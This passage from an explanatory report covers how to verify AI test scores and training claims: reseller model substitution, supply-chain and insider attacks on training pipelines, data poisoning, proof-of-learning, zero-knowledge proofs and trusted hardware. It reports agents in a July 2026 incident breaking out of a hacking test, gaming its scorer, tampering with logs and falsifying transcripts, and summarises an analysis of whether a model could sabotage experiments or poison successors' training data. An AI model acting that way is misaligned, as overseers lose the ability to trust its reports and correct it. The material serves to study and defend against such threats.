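|---|---|---|---|
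| Equality test (Gao and colleagues) | Samples from the service and from the original weights | About 23%, for typical alterations | 5% |
| Equality test (Zhang and colleagues) | Samples from the service and from the official model | 18.7% | 4.7% |
| Fingerprinting (Zhang and colleagues) | Answers to chosen questions; a library of known models | 5% | 3% |

With a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 endpoints with no substitution would typically produce about one false alarm, so false alarms alone cannot explain the 11 failures. After correcting for both kinds of error, the estimated share of substituted endpoints is about 47%, almost the same as the raw 46%. This assumes that the error rates also apply to real sellers, whose substitutes may be harder to recognise than the three the researchers chose.

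An endpoint can pass a fingerprint test and still perform very differently from the official one. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84% of a set of medical exam questions correctly through Google's own service but about 37% through each of the three resellers. Fingerprinting still identified all three as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the match was close for two of them. Zhang and colleagues could not determine the cause. Different settings or a limit on answer length might explain the gap, and neither would change which model was running.

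Safety research is vulnerable in the same way. The official Gemini service scored 0.90 for harmfulness when tested with one method for getting round a model's safety training, while the resellers scored about 0.67. Someone who tested only a reseller would have underestimated the risk from Google's model.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), the tester runs a trusted copy of the original weights and checks where the service's answers rank among that copy's answers. If the models are the same, the ranks should be evenly spread. *DiFR* (2025) explains that this test requires the probabilities the trusted copy assigns to each word, whereas the equality test needs only samples of text from both sides.

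*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes how to detect changes over time by repeatedly requesting a single token and tracking the average probabilities the service reports for it. According to the paper, this can reveal one step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods, which would make regular monitoring affordable. But the method works only with services that report probabilities, and it would miss a service that had run the wrong model from the first day, because there would be no change to detect.

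A dishonest provider can also try to evade the tests. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* describes providers that recognise benchmark questions and send those to the real model, or that mix answers from the real model with answers from a substitute. Mixing is effective because the distance in Gao and colleagues' test depends on the square of the substitute's share. If the substitute gives one answer in ten, the distance is a hundredth of what it would be if the substitute gave them all, and the tester needs far more samples to detect it. The rank-based test is reportedly more robust to mixing, but no test of outputs can rule out a substitute that gives a small enough share of the answers.

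### What a test report must name

Testers cannot fix a hosting service, but they can report what they tested in enough detail for readers to check whether it matches the system they use. The table lists the minimum to report, with examples from the charity's test.

| Item | Example | Mistake it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Hash of the signed file list, covering weights, tokenizer and configuration | Applying the score to an uncompressed or customised version |
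| Settings | Standing instructions, randomness setting, limit on answer length, one attempt per question | Blaming or crediting the model for the effect of a setting |
| Test | Hashes of the exam and harness; version of any grader | Comparing scores from different questions or marking rules |
| Dates | First and last question asked on 4 May 2026 | Applying the score to a model that changed later |

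If the charity had tested a hosted model, it could not have supplied a hash of the weights. It should instead have reported the company that answered the requests, the endpoint's address and the most specific version name available. Zhang and colleagues recommend that researchers disclose where their answers came from and verify it where they can. If a test lasts several days, the tester can send the same few dozen prompts at the beginning and the end and compare the answers statistically to help detect an update made during the test.

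The developer of a closed model could also log a hash of the weights, without releasing them, and sign a statement that a particular endpoint ran that file, with those settings, between two dates. Customers would still have to trust the statement unless the service ran on the kind of secure hardware described in a later section. Without such a statement, a tester can report only the score of whatever the service supplied under the model's name on the test dates.

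## How are training pipelines compromised, and what protects them?

Signed records don't reveal changes made while a training step was running or before anyone signed. Their value therefore depends on who could access the data, code and machines at those times, and on what safeguards restricted those people.

### Who can alter a pipeline, and where

| Who | What they can alter | What limits them |
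|---|---|---|
| Outsiders who publish data | Web pages, public code and shared datasets that a developer may collect | They can't tell whether their text will survive filtering |
| Suppliers of data and software | Labels, practice tasks, base models, software libraries | Customers may check what they receive |
| Insiders | Fine-tuning data, filters, graders, weights, test sets | Access rules, colleagues' reviews, the threat of prosecution |
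| Intruders | Anything that a stolen account or machine can reach | They have to get in and stay unnoticed |
| AI agents | The code, data and settings that staff ask them to produce | Reviews of their work and limits on their access |

Outsiders need the fewest resources. Many public datasets are lists of web addresses, and each user downloads the contents separately. If the owner of a listed site lets the domain lapse, someone else can buy it and change what later users receive. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), in joint guidance with agencies from the US, the UK and New Zealand, estimates that buying enough domains to poison a dataset effectively costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 in some. But these attackers have little control over the result. Banerjee and Aarne call the approach "spray and pray", because the developer may filter out the planted text or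 never select it.

Fine-tuning data mostly comes from private sources, so attackers usually need inside access to alter it. Someone with that access can also read the filters and write examples that pass them. Banerjee and Aarne suspect that companies vet this data less strictly than web text. They are also concerned about executives, who can often override security controls and present unusual access as a business need. The one route open to outsiders is customer feedback. If a developer trains on users' "thumbs up" ratings, a group of users could prompt the model to give biased answers and rate them highly.

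Banerjee and Aarne consider foreign states the most likely attackers. They think criminals seeking money are less likely to tamper with models, because theft and ransom pay better. The incidents below mostly fit that view. Criminals have repeatedly broken into AI developers' computers and, as far as anyone has reported, used the access to steal passwords and data. But they could sell a stolen password to someone who wants to alter a model.

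### What ordinary tests reveal

Ordinary tests reveal sabotage (making a model worse or more expensive to run) more readily than subversion (making it serve the attacker). If someone adds random noise to the weights during training, the model's prediction errors jump, which engineers can see by comparing the model with earlier checkpoints.

Tests can also reveal the crudest kind of subversion, a constant political slant, if evaluators ask enough questions about politics. Backdoors are much harder to find. Banerjee and Aarne also describe a "secret loyalty", in which a model works towards an attacker's goals in many situations without needing a trigger. They think that today's models can't do this, but that later ones may be able to.

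Sabotage can also go unnoticed if testers can't predict the score precisely. Suppose a developer trains a new kind of model and predicts a score between 70% and 78%. If sabotage lowers the score from 76% to 73%, the result still looks normal. The same drop would stand out if the developer were retraining a familiar model that had always scored within a point of 76%.

A saboteur can also damage the test instead of the model. For example, if a laboratory is testing whether a model can break into computer systems, someone could disable one of the tools in the harness so that the model fails more tasks and looks safer. Staff would probably investigate an unexpectedly low score in mathematics, but a low score on a dangerous ability is the result they hope for, so they have less reason to question it.

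### Stolen passwords and unaltered models

PyTorch, a software library that many researchers use to train models, has a "nightly" version that contains each day's changes. In December 2022, an attacker uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public index of Python software, under the same name as one of the nightly version's components. Installers gave the public index priority and fetched the attacker's copy. According to PyTorch's notice, the package copied access keys and other files from users' machines. Anyone who installed the nightly version on Linux in the usual way between 25 and 30 December received the package, but its malicious code ran only if their own code loaded it. The stable version was not affected.

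The notice describes theft and does not mention altered models or results, so the incident gives no particular reason to doubt a published score. A researcher who trained a model that week could still check which software versions the run used. If the run loaded the malicious package, the researcher could repeat a short stretch of training on a clean machine and compare the results.

A similar attack in March 2026 hit LiteLLM, a tool for sending requests to many companies' models through one interface. A test harness could easily depend on it. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the attack to Trivy, a security scanner in the team's build process. The attacker apparently used stolen credentials to upload two malicious versions directly to PyPI, bypassing that process. The team says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, but NHS Digital's *LiteLLM PyPI Package Compromise* gives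 times three hours apart. Trend Micro, a security company, says people noticed the attack only because a bug in the malware crashed their machines.

The malware stole passwords and access keys. According to Nolan's *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (2026), the victims included Mercor, which recruits experts to produce training data for Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Meta suspended its work with Mercor, and OpenAI and Anthropic opened investigations, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026).

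The main concern was that the attackers had seen confidential material, including the companies' training methods. Such a leak can make later measurements less reliable even if nobody alters a file. If the leaked material includes practice tasks or grading instructions, another developer's training data may eventually contain them, and an attacker can study them to write data that will pass the checks. If anyone recorded hashes when the work was done, Mercor's customers could compare past deliveries with them to rule out alteration.

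LiteLLM's team compared 20 earlier PyPI releases of its software with the corresponding source code and found them clean. LiteLLM reported after a public meeting that an outside firm, Veria Labs, had reviewed the findings. A developer can't check model weights this way, because there is no source text from which to derive them quickly.

### Malicious models on public hubs

Some attackers put malware in model files. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, several freely shared models in 2023 and early 2024 contained programs that could steal data or give an attacker control of the user's machine. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes how a fake OpenAI page reached the top of the site's trending list. The headline gives 244,000 affected users, which may be a count of downloads. The files fetched the malware only when someone ran them, so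 a scan of the page's contents could not detect it.

These attacks target the computer, but they also cast doubt on any test results later produced on it, since the intruder could have changed them. A tester can resolve this doubt by repeating the test on a clean machine with files whose hashes match the originals.

An altered model can also answer most questions normally. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Is Getting Smarter. Is Your Supply Chain Keeping Up?* describes how, in 2023, researchers modified a popular open model to spread misinformation in response to certain prompts and uploaded it to a public hub. The model passed normal tests. This was the researchers' own demonstration, although the article calls it a backdoor "in the wild". Comparing hashes would have shown that the file differed from the original.

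### An insider at ByteDance

In October 2024, ByteDance, TikTok's owner, confirmed that an intern had interfered with his own team's model training. The company said this did not affect the project or its business (Lv, *TikTok Owner ByteDance Confirms Intern Sabotaged AI Model Training*). It later sued him for $1.1 million (Insurance Journal, 2024, *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case*), far less than the $10 million in damage mentioned in the headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*.

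People Matters' *ByteDance sues intern for $1M over AI sabotage* lists allegations that the intern inserted random delays, ended training runs, reversed training steps and altered colleagues' weights. He also allegedly attended the meetings where colleagues tried to diagnose the problems, and used what he learned to refine his methods. ByteDance says it found him through an internal review prompted by the disruption.

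If the allegations are true, the team's experiments from that period are doubtful, even if no released product was affected. Researchers choose training methods by comparing runs. The team could have rejected the better of two methods because somebody had damaged its run, then used the worse one to build later models. The team could check by repeating its most important comparisons from checkpoints saved before the interference began. Outsiders can't tell from ByteDance's statement whether the team did this.

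### Agents that attacked their own test

In the July 2026 incident mentioned earlier, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a hacking test. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). This incident is the clearest case described here of damage to a measurement.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that within four hours the agents found a cheat that worked on any task in the test, ExploitGym. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. A high score from those runs would therefore be poor evidence of hacking skill on the test's tasks, although the break-in is strong evidence of hacking skill in general.

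The transcripts were unreliable too. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a second-hand account, reports that the agents had falsified 7% of the transcripts examined.

OpenAI was slow to realise what had happened. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), the company learned its agents were responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and was told they had already been cancelled. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI had failed to act on several earlier signs that models were breaking out of their test environments. CyberScoop reports that the behaviour had emerged in the company's research environment more than two months before the incident.

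Other tests run in that environment since May might therefore also need checking. The outside investigation cannot settle whether they do. Wijk and Cotra, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July (Fortune, 2026).

### Protections and the failures they address

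| Protection | Failure it addresses | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Least access: people, programs and agents can reach only what their task requires | One stolen password or resentful employee endangers the whole pipeline | Some people need broad access |
| Two-person approval of changes to data, filters, graders and weights | One person makes a harmful change alone | The second person approves without looking, or is an accomplice |
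| Isolated, repeatable builds | Someone tampers with software while a machine assembles it | The source code was already bad |
| Pinned dependencies: the exact version of every outside package is fixed | A malicious update installs itself | The fixed version has a flaw that nobody repairs |
| Tamper-evident logs | Someone hides a change by editing the record | The original entry was false |
| Quarantine of new data | Poisoned or faulty data go straight into training | The data pass inspection |
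| Separate custody of test sets | Training staff or the model see the answers or change the marks | Repeated scores gradually reveal what the test rewards |

*Pinning*, which means specifying the exact version of a package to install, protected many people from the LiteLLM attack. Users who had pinned an earlier version did not receive the malicious ones, and neither did users of the official packaged version, whose dependencies were pinned. A rule against installing releases less than a week old would have avoided both this attack and PyTorch's, provided someone else found the problem first. But waiting also delays fixes. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe how many organisations had trouble replacing Log4j, a logging tool with a serious flaw, because it lay up to twelve layers deep in other software. Developers who pin their software need an inventory of it and a quick way to approve urgent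 fixes.

Two-person approval helps most when the reviewers work independently. If each reviewer catches 60% of harmful changes, one reviewer lets 40% through, while two independent reviewers let through 16%. If the second reviewer usually trusts the first, close to 40% still get through. Banerjee and Aarne recommend that more than one person approve changes to datasets and filters, and that more than one person approve a model before a company deploys it.

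In a *repeatable build*, two parties build the same source code separately and compare the hashes of the results. A mismatch suggests one of the machines has a problem. Model training rarely repeats exactly, partly because chips working in parallel may add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. The weights also change too often during a run to have a fixed hash to check against. Banerjee and Aarne suggest saving the full state of training at every step, but expect storage to be a major obstacle. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, saving the weights alone for 100,000 steps would take 14 million gigabytes.

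*Quarantine* means keeping new data where no training program can read it until staff have checked it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends checking data before accepting it, signing it on arrival, and verifying the database's certificate before each training run. If the certificate fails verification, staff should abort the run and audit the database. The Centre also recommends that lists of web addresses include a hash of each page's content, so that users can discard anything that has changed.

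A filter would have to be extraordinarily accurate to stop a determined attacker. In the poisoning experiments described earlier, 250 documents were enough. If a filter removes 99.9% of poisoned documents, an attacker who wants 250 to get through has to publish about 250,000. Banerjee and Aarne calculate that these would make up only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens, assuming that 250 documents would still be enough for such a large model. Stricter filters also discard good text, and a developer who wrongly removed 1% of that training set would lose a trillion tokens.

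Staff can test the filter for tampering by occasionally adding samples that it should catch. If those samples start getting through, the filter has broken or someone has weakened it.

*Separate custody* protects the test rather than the model. The housing charity could ask an adviser who has no part in training to keep the 100 new questions on a separate computer, run the test there, and report only the total score. The training team could still learn something from repeated scores, so the adviser should limit the number of attempts. For an agent, the scoring program must also run, and the log must be stored, on a machine the agent cannot write to. After the July incident, OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* announced tighter network and access controls, confined execution, regular security testing and closer monitoring.

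### What the guidance leaves open

The joint guidance of May 2025 is voluntary and written mainly for organisations that use AI rather than those that train the largest models. Phrases such as "where feasible" qualify many of its recommendations. It advises buyers to strongly consider requiring suppliers to certify that their data and models are free from *known* compromised data. A supplier could honestly sign such a certificate for a dataset containing undiscovered poison. None of the guidance's ten general practices covers two-person approval, the integrity of graders or custody of test sets.

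NIST addresses developers more directly in Special Publication 800-218A (2024), which extends its advice on secure software development to generative AI. It recommends protecting training data, test data and weights against unauthorised changes, checking data for signs of poisoning, and documenting which data have no known provenance. This publication is also voluntary, and NIST lets each organisation decide how thorough the checks should be.

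Banerjee and Aarne's report is the most specific of the three about preventing changes. It recommends storage that nobody can overwrite, regular re-hashing of datasets, and a log of every filter and transformation applied to them. But it excludes attacks that slow down training or introduce bugs into the training infrastructure, which is roughly what ByteDance's intern allegedly did. Banerjee and Aarne also acknowledge that many of their measures slow down work, which discourages companies from adopting them.

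They note that the research organisation RAND has a framework for preventing the theft of model weights, but that no equivalent defines levels of protection against tampering. They propose that NIST write one, which would also be voluntary. Until such levels exist, a developer can truthfully say that it "uses access controls" even if 300 employees can each change a grader alone. An evaluator would learn more by asking how many people can do that and whether they can also delete the log.

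### When a model writes the training code

AI agents increasingly do the work of the insiders in the table above. Anthropic said in June 2026 that its Claude models had written more than 80% of the code merged into its shared codebase in May. This self-reported figure measures how much code the models wrote, not how many decisions they made. People and other software still review at least part of the code.

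Even without harmful intent, a model that writes most of the code can make the same mistake in several places. For example, if it uses the wrong definition of a copied test question in both the filter that removes copies and the program that checks the filter, the check will pass despite the error. Two engineers working separately would be less likely to make the same mistake. A developer can reduce this risk by having a person, or a model from another company, write the check without seeing the filter.

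Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026 considers whether Claude Mythos Preview might cause such damage deliberately. The model could tamper with a few well-chosen experiments so that their results reversed and misled the company's safety research, or it could plant flaws in code for later models to exploit. Anthropic says it reviews security-relevant code much more consistently than early-stage research code. That is sensible for preventing break-ins, but experiments that influence how a company trains or tests its models may begin as early-stage research code.

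Anthropic also considers whether Mythos Preview could poison the training data of its successors, since staff use it to write and edit such data. To give a successor consistently harmful goals, it would have to add enough data to change the new model, keep each example subtle, and keep the amount of suspicious material small enough to avoid an investigation. Anthropic thinks it would be easier to create data for a behaviour that appears only in certain situations, or data that weakens a future monitor, whose training data the company usually reviews less strictly. In both cases, though, the model would have to write code to produce the data without other monitoring software detecting it.

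| Reason for thinking the poisoning unlikely | Anthropic's rating |
|---|---|
| Tests and monitoring have found essentially no sign of a motive | Moderate |
| Staff filter and spot-check training data | Weak |
| Future audits and data reviews will probably be better | Weak |

Anthropic rates data review as weak because its automatic filters cover "much, but not all" of the data, and because someone could alter a small part of a dataset after filtering. It still expects to catch large or blatant poisoning attempts. It adds that a single lapse by the model would not be enough, because poisoning would take more data than one session can produce. The assessment excludes traits that a successor picks up just from training on Mythos Preview's ordinary output. Anthropic concludes that the overall risk from the model's own harmful actions is very low, but higher than for its earlier models.

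The highest-rated reason is better evidence against accidental harm than against a deliberate attack. If poor training had accidentally given Mythos Preview harmful goals, months of heavy use inside the company would probably have produced some sign of them, but that use might not have revealed a planted backdoor. Anthropic accepts that it cannot definitively rule out deliberate corruption of its training data. Better data review would help in both cases, because a reviewer can find a poisoned file without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

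## Can an outsider verify how a model was trained?

A signed provenance record still depends on the developer's account of what happened during training. The developer holds the data, the weights and the machines, and usually wants to keep all three private. An outsider who wants to verify the account can ask for evidence that a computer can check, or send inspectors.

Sometimes an evaluator can avoid the problem. Talwar, whose results on memorised test questions were discussed earlier, also considers an evaluator who has fresh inputs without known answers and can make extra queries to the model. Suppose the correct answer for an input *x* is *f*(*x*), and that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). The evaluator can choose *r* at random, so that the model has probably never seen *r* or *x* + *r*, and compare the model's answer for *x* with its answer for *x* + *r* minus its answer for *r*.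 This technique, called self-correction, comes from program testing. It works only for tasks with a suitable mathematical structure, which legal advice, for example, lacks.

### Re-running part of the training

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) proposed that developers keep a training log that someone else can replay. The developer saves a checkpoint every *k* steps (weight updates), records which examples each step used, and commits to those examples with hashes. A verifier later loads one checkpoint, repeats the next *k* steps with the same examples and settings, and measures how far the resulting weights are from the next saved checkpoint. The segment passes if the distance is below a threshold.

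The log's starting point also has to be credible. If a developer claims to have started from random weights, the verifier can test whether they look random. In the experiments, one image classifier's weights failed that test after an average of seven training steps, and another's failed after a single step. A developer who starts from an existing model has to supply that model's log as well, so the housing charity would need a log from the maker of its base model.

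A company that can afford to train a large language model can also afford the disks needed to store its checkpoints. Jia and colleagues found that saving one checkpoint per pass through the data, which many developers do anyway, was enough for their two classifiers, but the larger one, ResNet-50, has only around 25 million weights. For a language model with 70 billion weights, 1,000 checkpoints at 140 gigabytes each would take up 140,000 gigabytes. Replaying a segment of training also requires the running averages that the training software keeps for each weight, which can take up several times as much space as the weights themselves.

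Proof-of-learning was originally meant to settle disputes over who owns a model. Faking a training log was supposed to take a thief who had only the finished weights at least as much computation as training the model. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022), co-written by several of the method's inventors, showed that it could take much less. The paper attributed this weakness to the verifier's error threshold, which has to allow for harmless differences between machines and so gives a forger room to hide false steps, and to a shortcut in which the verifier re-ran only the largest updates. A forger who knew that rule could influence which updates the verifier would check.

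Fang and colleagues concluded that nobody can build a provably robust version without a better theory of how deep learning reaches its final weights. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) describes a related difficulty. The distance reduces the differences across all weights to a single number, so several quite different checkpoints can fall below the same threshold.

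A developer hiding part of its own training run can cheat more easily than someone who stole the model, because the developer knows the random numbers and all the intermediate weights. The verifier can keep the developer from predicting which segments will be checked by choosing them at random after the developer has committed to the whole log. To keep the developer from hiding changes within the margin allowed for hardware differences, the verifier also needs a way to make two machines produce exactly the same results.

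### Why identical runs give different weights

Computers round numbers, so the order of addition can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, adds the other 0.4, and rounds to 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. A graphics processor (GPU) splits each long sum among thousands of small units and may combine their results in a different order each time.

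These differences grow because each step starts from the weights that the previous one produced. Jia and colleagues repeated the training of a small classifier with the same starting weights, data order and settings. They expressed the gap between the two results as a fraction of the gap between two independently trained models. Repeating a single step produced a gap of at most 0.001, but repeating all 78,000 steps produced a gap of about 0.96, so the repeated model was almost as far from the original as an independently trained one. A verifier can therefore check short segments but cannot retrain the whole model and expect to get the same weights.

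Software libraries have settings that force some operations to run in a fixed order. With these settings, the gap after a full run fell to about 0.57, but training became much slower and the classifier lost more than a percentage point of accuracy. The settings did not reduce the gap for the larger classifier.

Another remedy is to change the arithmetic. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) uses fixed-point numbers, which are whole multiples of a small unit such as 1/16,384, so adding them in any order gives the same total. Together, the fixed-point numbers and other approximations in the system raised the model's perplexity, a measure of its error in predicting text, by 2–3%.

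Developers can also record how they rounded. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 method by Megha Srivastava and colleagues that calculates each value more precisely than necessary and then rounds it. Rounding removes most of the small differences between machines, but not when a value lies near a boundary. For example, one machine may get 2.4999 and round to 2, while another gets 2.5001 and rounds to 3. The developer logs which way it rounded in these close cases, and the verifier rounds the same way. Srivastava's team obtained identical weights on different kinds of GPU for models up to the size of GPT-2 (117 million weights).

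If a verifier can repeat a training segment exactly, it can compare hashes of the two results and reject any difference. A forger then has no error tolerance to exploit in the segments the verifier checks.

### Thirty segments out of a thousand

Re-running every segment would take as much computation as the original training, so verifiers have to sample. Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 equal segments and the verifier re-runs 30 of them, chosen at random. If 100 segments are false, the chance that all 30 are genuine is roughly 0.9^30, or 4%, so the verifier finds a false one about 96% of the time. If only one segment is false, the chance of choosing it is 30 in 1,000, or 3%.

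| False segments out of 1,000 | Chance that 30 re-runs include one | Re-runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96% | 29 |
| 10 | 26% | 258 |
| 1 | 3% | 950 |

If the training run cost $100 million, re-running 30 segments of it would cost about $3 million. The verifier could then be fairly sure that the developer had not invented a tenth of the log. Being equally sure that the developer had not falsified even one segment would cost $95 million.

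This is a serious limit because the poisoning experiments described earlier succeeded with only 250 documents. If an insider secretly added that many to one segment, 30 random re-runs would miss the segment 97% of the time. If the insider put one document in each of 250 segments, the verifier would almost certainly re-run an affected segment, but a single extra document might change the weights by less than the threshold. If re-runs reproduced the training exactly, the verifier would detect even that small a change.

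Neither sampling nor exact repetition would detect poisoned documents that were in the web crawl from the beginning. The log would list them, the training would have used them as stated, and every segment would pass verification.

### Checking which data the model learned from

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) has a goal closer to what an evaluator needs. It defines a *proof of training data* as any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier of which data produced a given set of weights. The paper's own procedures replay logs and add two ideas.

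The developer commits to a random seed before training. The seed is the number from which software generates all the "random" choices in a run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. Without this commitment, a developer could try many seeds and keep one that suited a hidden purpose. The theorem on undetectable backdoors described earlier relied on tampering with these random choices.

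Choi and colleagues also use a model's brief overfitting to recent training data. Shortly after training on a document, a model predicts it unusually well, and the advantage then fades. If the training log lists certain documents as used between two checkpoints, the verifier can check whether the later checkpoint has this temporary advantage on them. This takes much less computing than repeating the training. They report that their procedures caught a wide variety of attacks, including every attack then known from research on proof-of-learning.

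Confirming that a model learned from a declared document is easier than ruling out an undeclared one. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists how to verify that a developer did *not* use a given dataset as a question for future research. It also notes that the procedure by Choi and colleagues applies only when the developer knows all the data before training begins. This excludes reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own attempts during training. Anthropic and OpenAI accidentally exposed models' reasoning to graders during reinforcement learning.

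Secrecy is the other obstacle, because the verifier has to see the training data, the weights and the code. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) considers a trust that would license approved data and check that developers had used nothing else. A developer might train first on a private collection and then on the approved data, so the trust would ask for a log of the whole run. Companies may hesitate to hand over their checkpoints. Encryption doesn't solve this, because the trust would have to decrypt the weights to repeat the training.

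### Zero-knowledge proofs

A *zero-knowledge proof* lets a developer show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. The developer first commits to the data and weights, which fixes them without disclosing them. Software then rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, and the developer proves it knows values that satisfy all of them.

Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, explain how this works for neural networks, where most of the calculation is adding up products of numbers. A procedure called *sumcheck* lets a verifier check a sum of about a million terms (2^20) in 20 short rounds. In each round, the verifier sends a random number and the developer replies with a short formula. If the developer began with a false total, the verifier will almost certainly catch it by the last round. For functions that are hard to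 express as sums and products, the developer instead proves that each input-output pair appears in an agreed table.

Anyone can check the finished proof in seconds or less, but producing it takes a lot of computation and memory. The developer has to account for every intermediate value in the calculation. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, this takes about 2,900 gigabytes of GPU memory in total. An 80-gigabyte chip can do it only because the software handles one layer at a time. Many proof systems also use numbers of about 256 bits, which AI chips handle inefficiently because they are designed for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers.

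Proofs of training have so far covered small models or small changes. Liang and colleagues cite Kaizen, a 2024 system that proves full training steps for an image classifier. *VeriLoRA* (2025) proves fine-tuning with LoRA add-ons. Verifiable Fine-Tuning, a system by Akgül and colleagues, also covers only add-ons of this kind.

| System | What one proof covers | Largest model reported | Time to produce the proof |
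|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One step of full training | VGG-11, an image classifier | About 15 minutes |
| VeriLoRA | One step of add-on fine-tuning | 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | One step of add-on fine-tuning | Not stated | 17 to 31 seconds |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on chosen text | 13 billion weights | 131 seconds for the operations measured |

The times come from different hardware and security settings, so they cannot be used to rank the systems. According to Xia and colleagues, VeriLoRA takes about a thousand times as long to prove a training step as to perform it. If the same ratio applied to pretraining, proving a month-long run would take about 83 years on the same machines.

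Proving small training jobs is more realistic. If the charity's fine-tuning took 200 steps of the size that VeriLoRA handles, the proofs would take between 7 and 14 hours. The charity could then prove that its add-on came from a particular base model and training set. The proof would not cover how the maker of the base model had trained that model.

Akgül and colleagues connect the proof to the kind of provenance record described earlier. The developer commits to a dataset in which every example is labelled with its source, licence and subject. The proof shows that each training batch came from that dataset and that the batches stayed within declared limits, such as at most 5% medical examples. A verifier can confirm this without seeing any of the examples. The proof relies on the developer's labels, though, so a medical example labelled "general" would not count towards the medical limit.

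The preprint concludes that verifiable fine-tuning is "feasible today". This is hard to assess because it names neither the base model nor its size, and proof time depends heavily on both. Some of the figures are also inconsistent. One pass through 200,000 training examples in batches of 64 takes about 3,000 steps, but the results give 10,000. At 16.8 seconds each, proving 10,000 steps one after another would take nearly two days.

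The system by Liang and colleagues lets a developer prove how a finished checkpoint scored on test text chosen by an auditor. The developer commits to the checkpoint before the auditor chooses the text, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit the test. The work required for the proof doesn't depend on how long the training took. The system proves nothing about the training process, despite the words "proof of training" in the paper's full title.

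This would make a reported score more trustworthy for a model whose weights are secret. It would not show whether the training data already contained the test text, and a test chosen by an auditor is no more likely than any other to contain a rare trigger. The proof applies to a version of the weights rounded to whole numbers, which may score slightly differently from the released model. The 131 seconds is the sum of separate measurements of the main operations, not the time for one complete proof.

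### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of memory that even the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or alter. The chip hashes the program and signs a report containing the hash with a key that the manufacturer installed. If the program also hashes the data it reads and the weights it writes, the report links all three.

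This approach is far faster than a zero-knowledge proof, because the chip performs the ordinary calculation once. Akgül and colleagues added a protected environment to their system, which increased running time by 3–6%. But the environment covered only the software that selected data and controlled the run, so the figure doesn't include any slowdown from protecting the main calculations.

Secure hardware could also solve the problem of hosted models from the earlier section on test reports. A service could run the model in a protected environment, and the customer's software could check the signed hash of the weights before sending a question. Zero-knowledge proofs can also verify which model is running, but more slowly. According to the survey by Xia and colleagues, the DeepProve system proves up to 174 tokens a minute for a model with 124 million weights. The company Attestable claims 53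 tokens a *second* for a model with 31 billion, but its evidence is a blog post that nobody has peer-reviewed.

Users of secure hardware have to trust the chip's manufacturer and the design of the protected environment. In October 2025, researchers described TEE.fail, an attack that let someone with physical access to a server extract signing keys from Intel's secure hardware, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A cloud customer can reasonably hope that the cloud company won't do this. A regulator checking a developer is in a weaker position, because the developer has a motive to deceive the regulator and may own the servers.

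### Could a developer prove that an exam was absent?

The charity's earlier problem shows how these methods might be combined. The charity wanted the makers of its parent models to establish that no more than 30 of its 300 exam questions were in the models' training data, but the makers did not want to reveal that data.

A maker could run a search program in secure hardware. The program would read the corpus, compute its Merkle root, count the matching questions, and release a signed report containing the root, the count and the hash of the program. The charity would learn nothing about the contents of the corpus except the count.

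The charity would still need evidence that the maker trained the model on this corpus, since a maker could search a cleaned copy. If the maker had also trained the model on secure hardware, the root in the training report should match the root in the search report. Otherwise the charity would have to rely on someone re-running a sample of training segments, and that person would need access to the data.

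The search program also has to recognise reworded questions. In the contamination experiments described earlier, researchers used a language model to judge whether two texts posed the same task. Running that model takes about as long as usual in secure hardware, but could be too slow to be practical in a zero-knowledge proof. The zkLLM system, which Xia and colleagues include in their survey, needs about 0.39 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights. At that speed, one GPU would take about 12,000 years to process a trillion tokens. A developer could use a faster filter to reduce the number of texts the model has to judge, but would then have to prove that the filter had been applied correctly.

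### Models that anyone can inspect

Some developers avoid these problems by publishing their training data, code and checkpoints, as Olmo 3's developers do. The research group EleutherAI did the same for Pythia, a set of language models with up to 12 billion weights. It released 154 checkpoints per model, along with the exact order in which it trained the models on the data.

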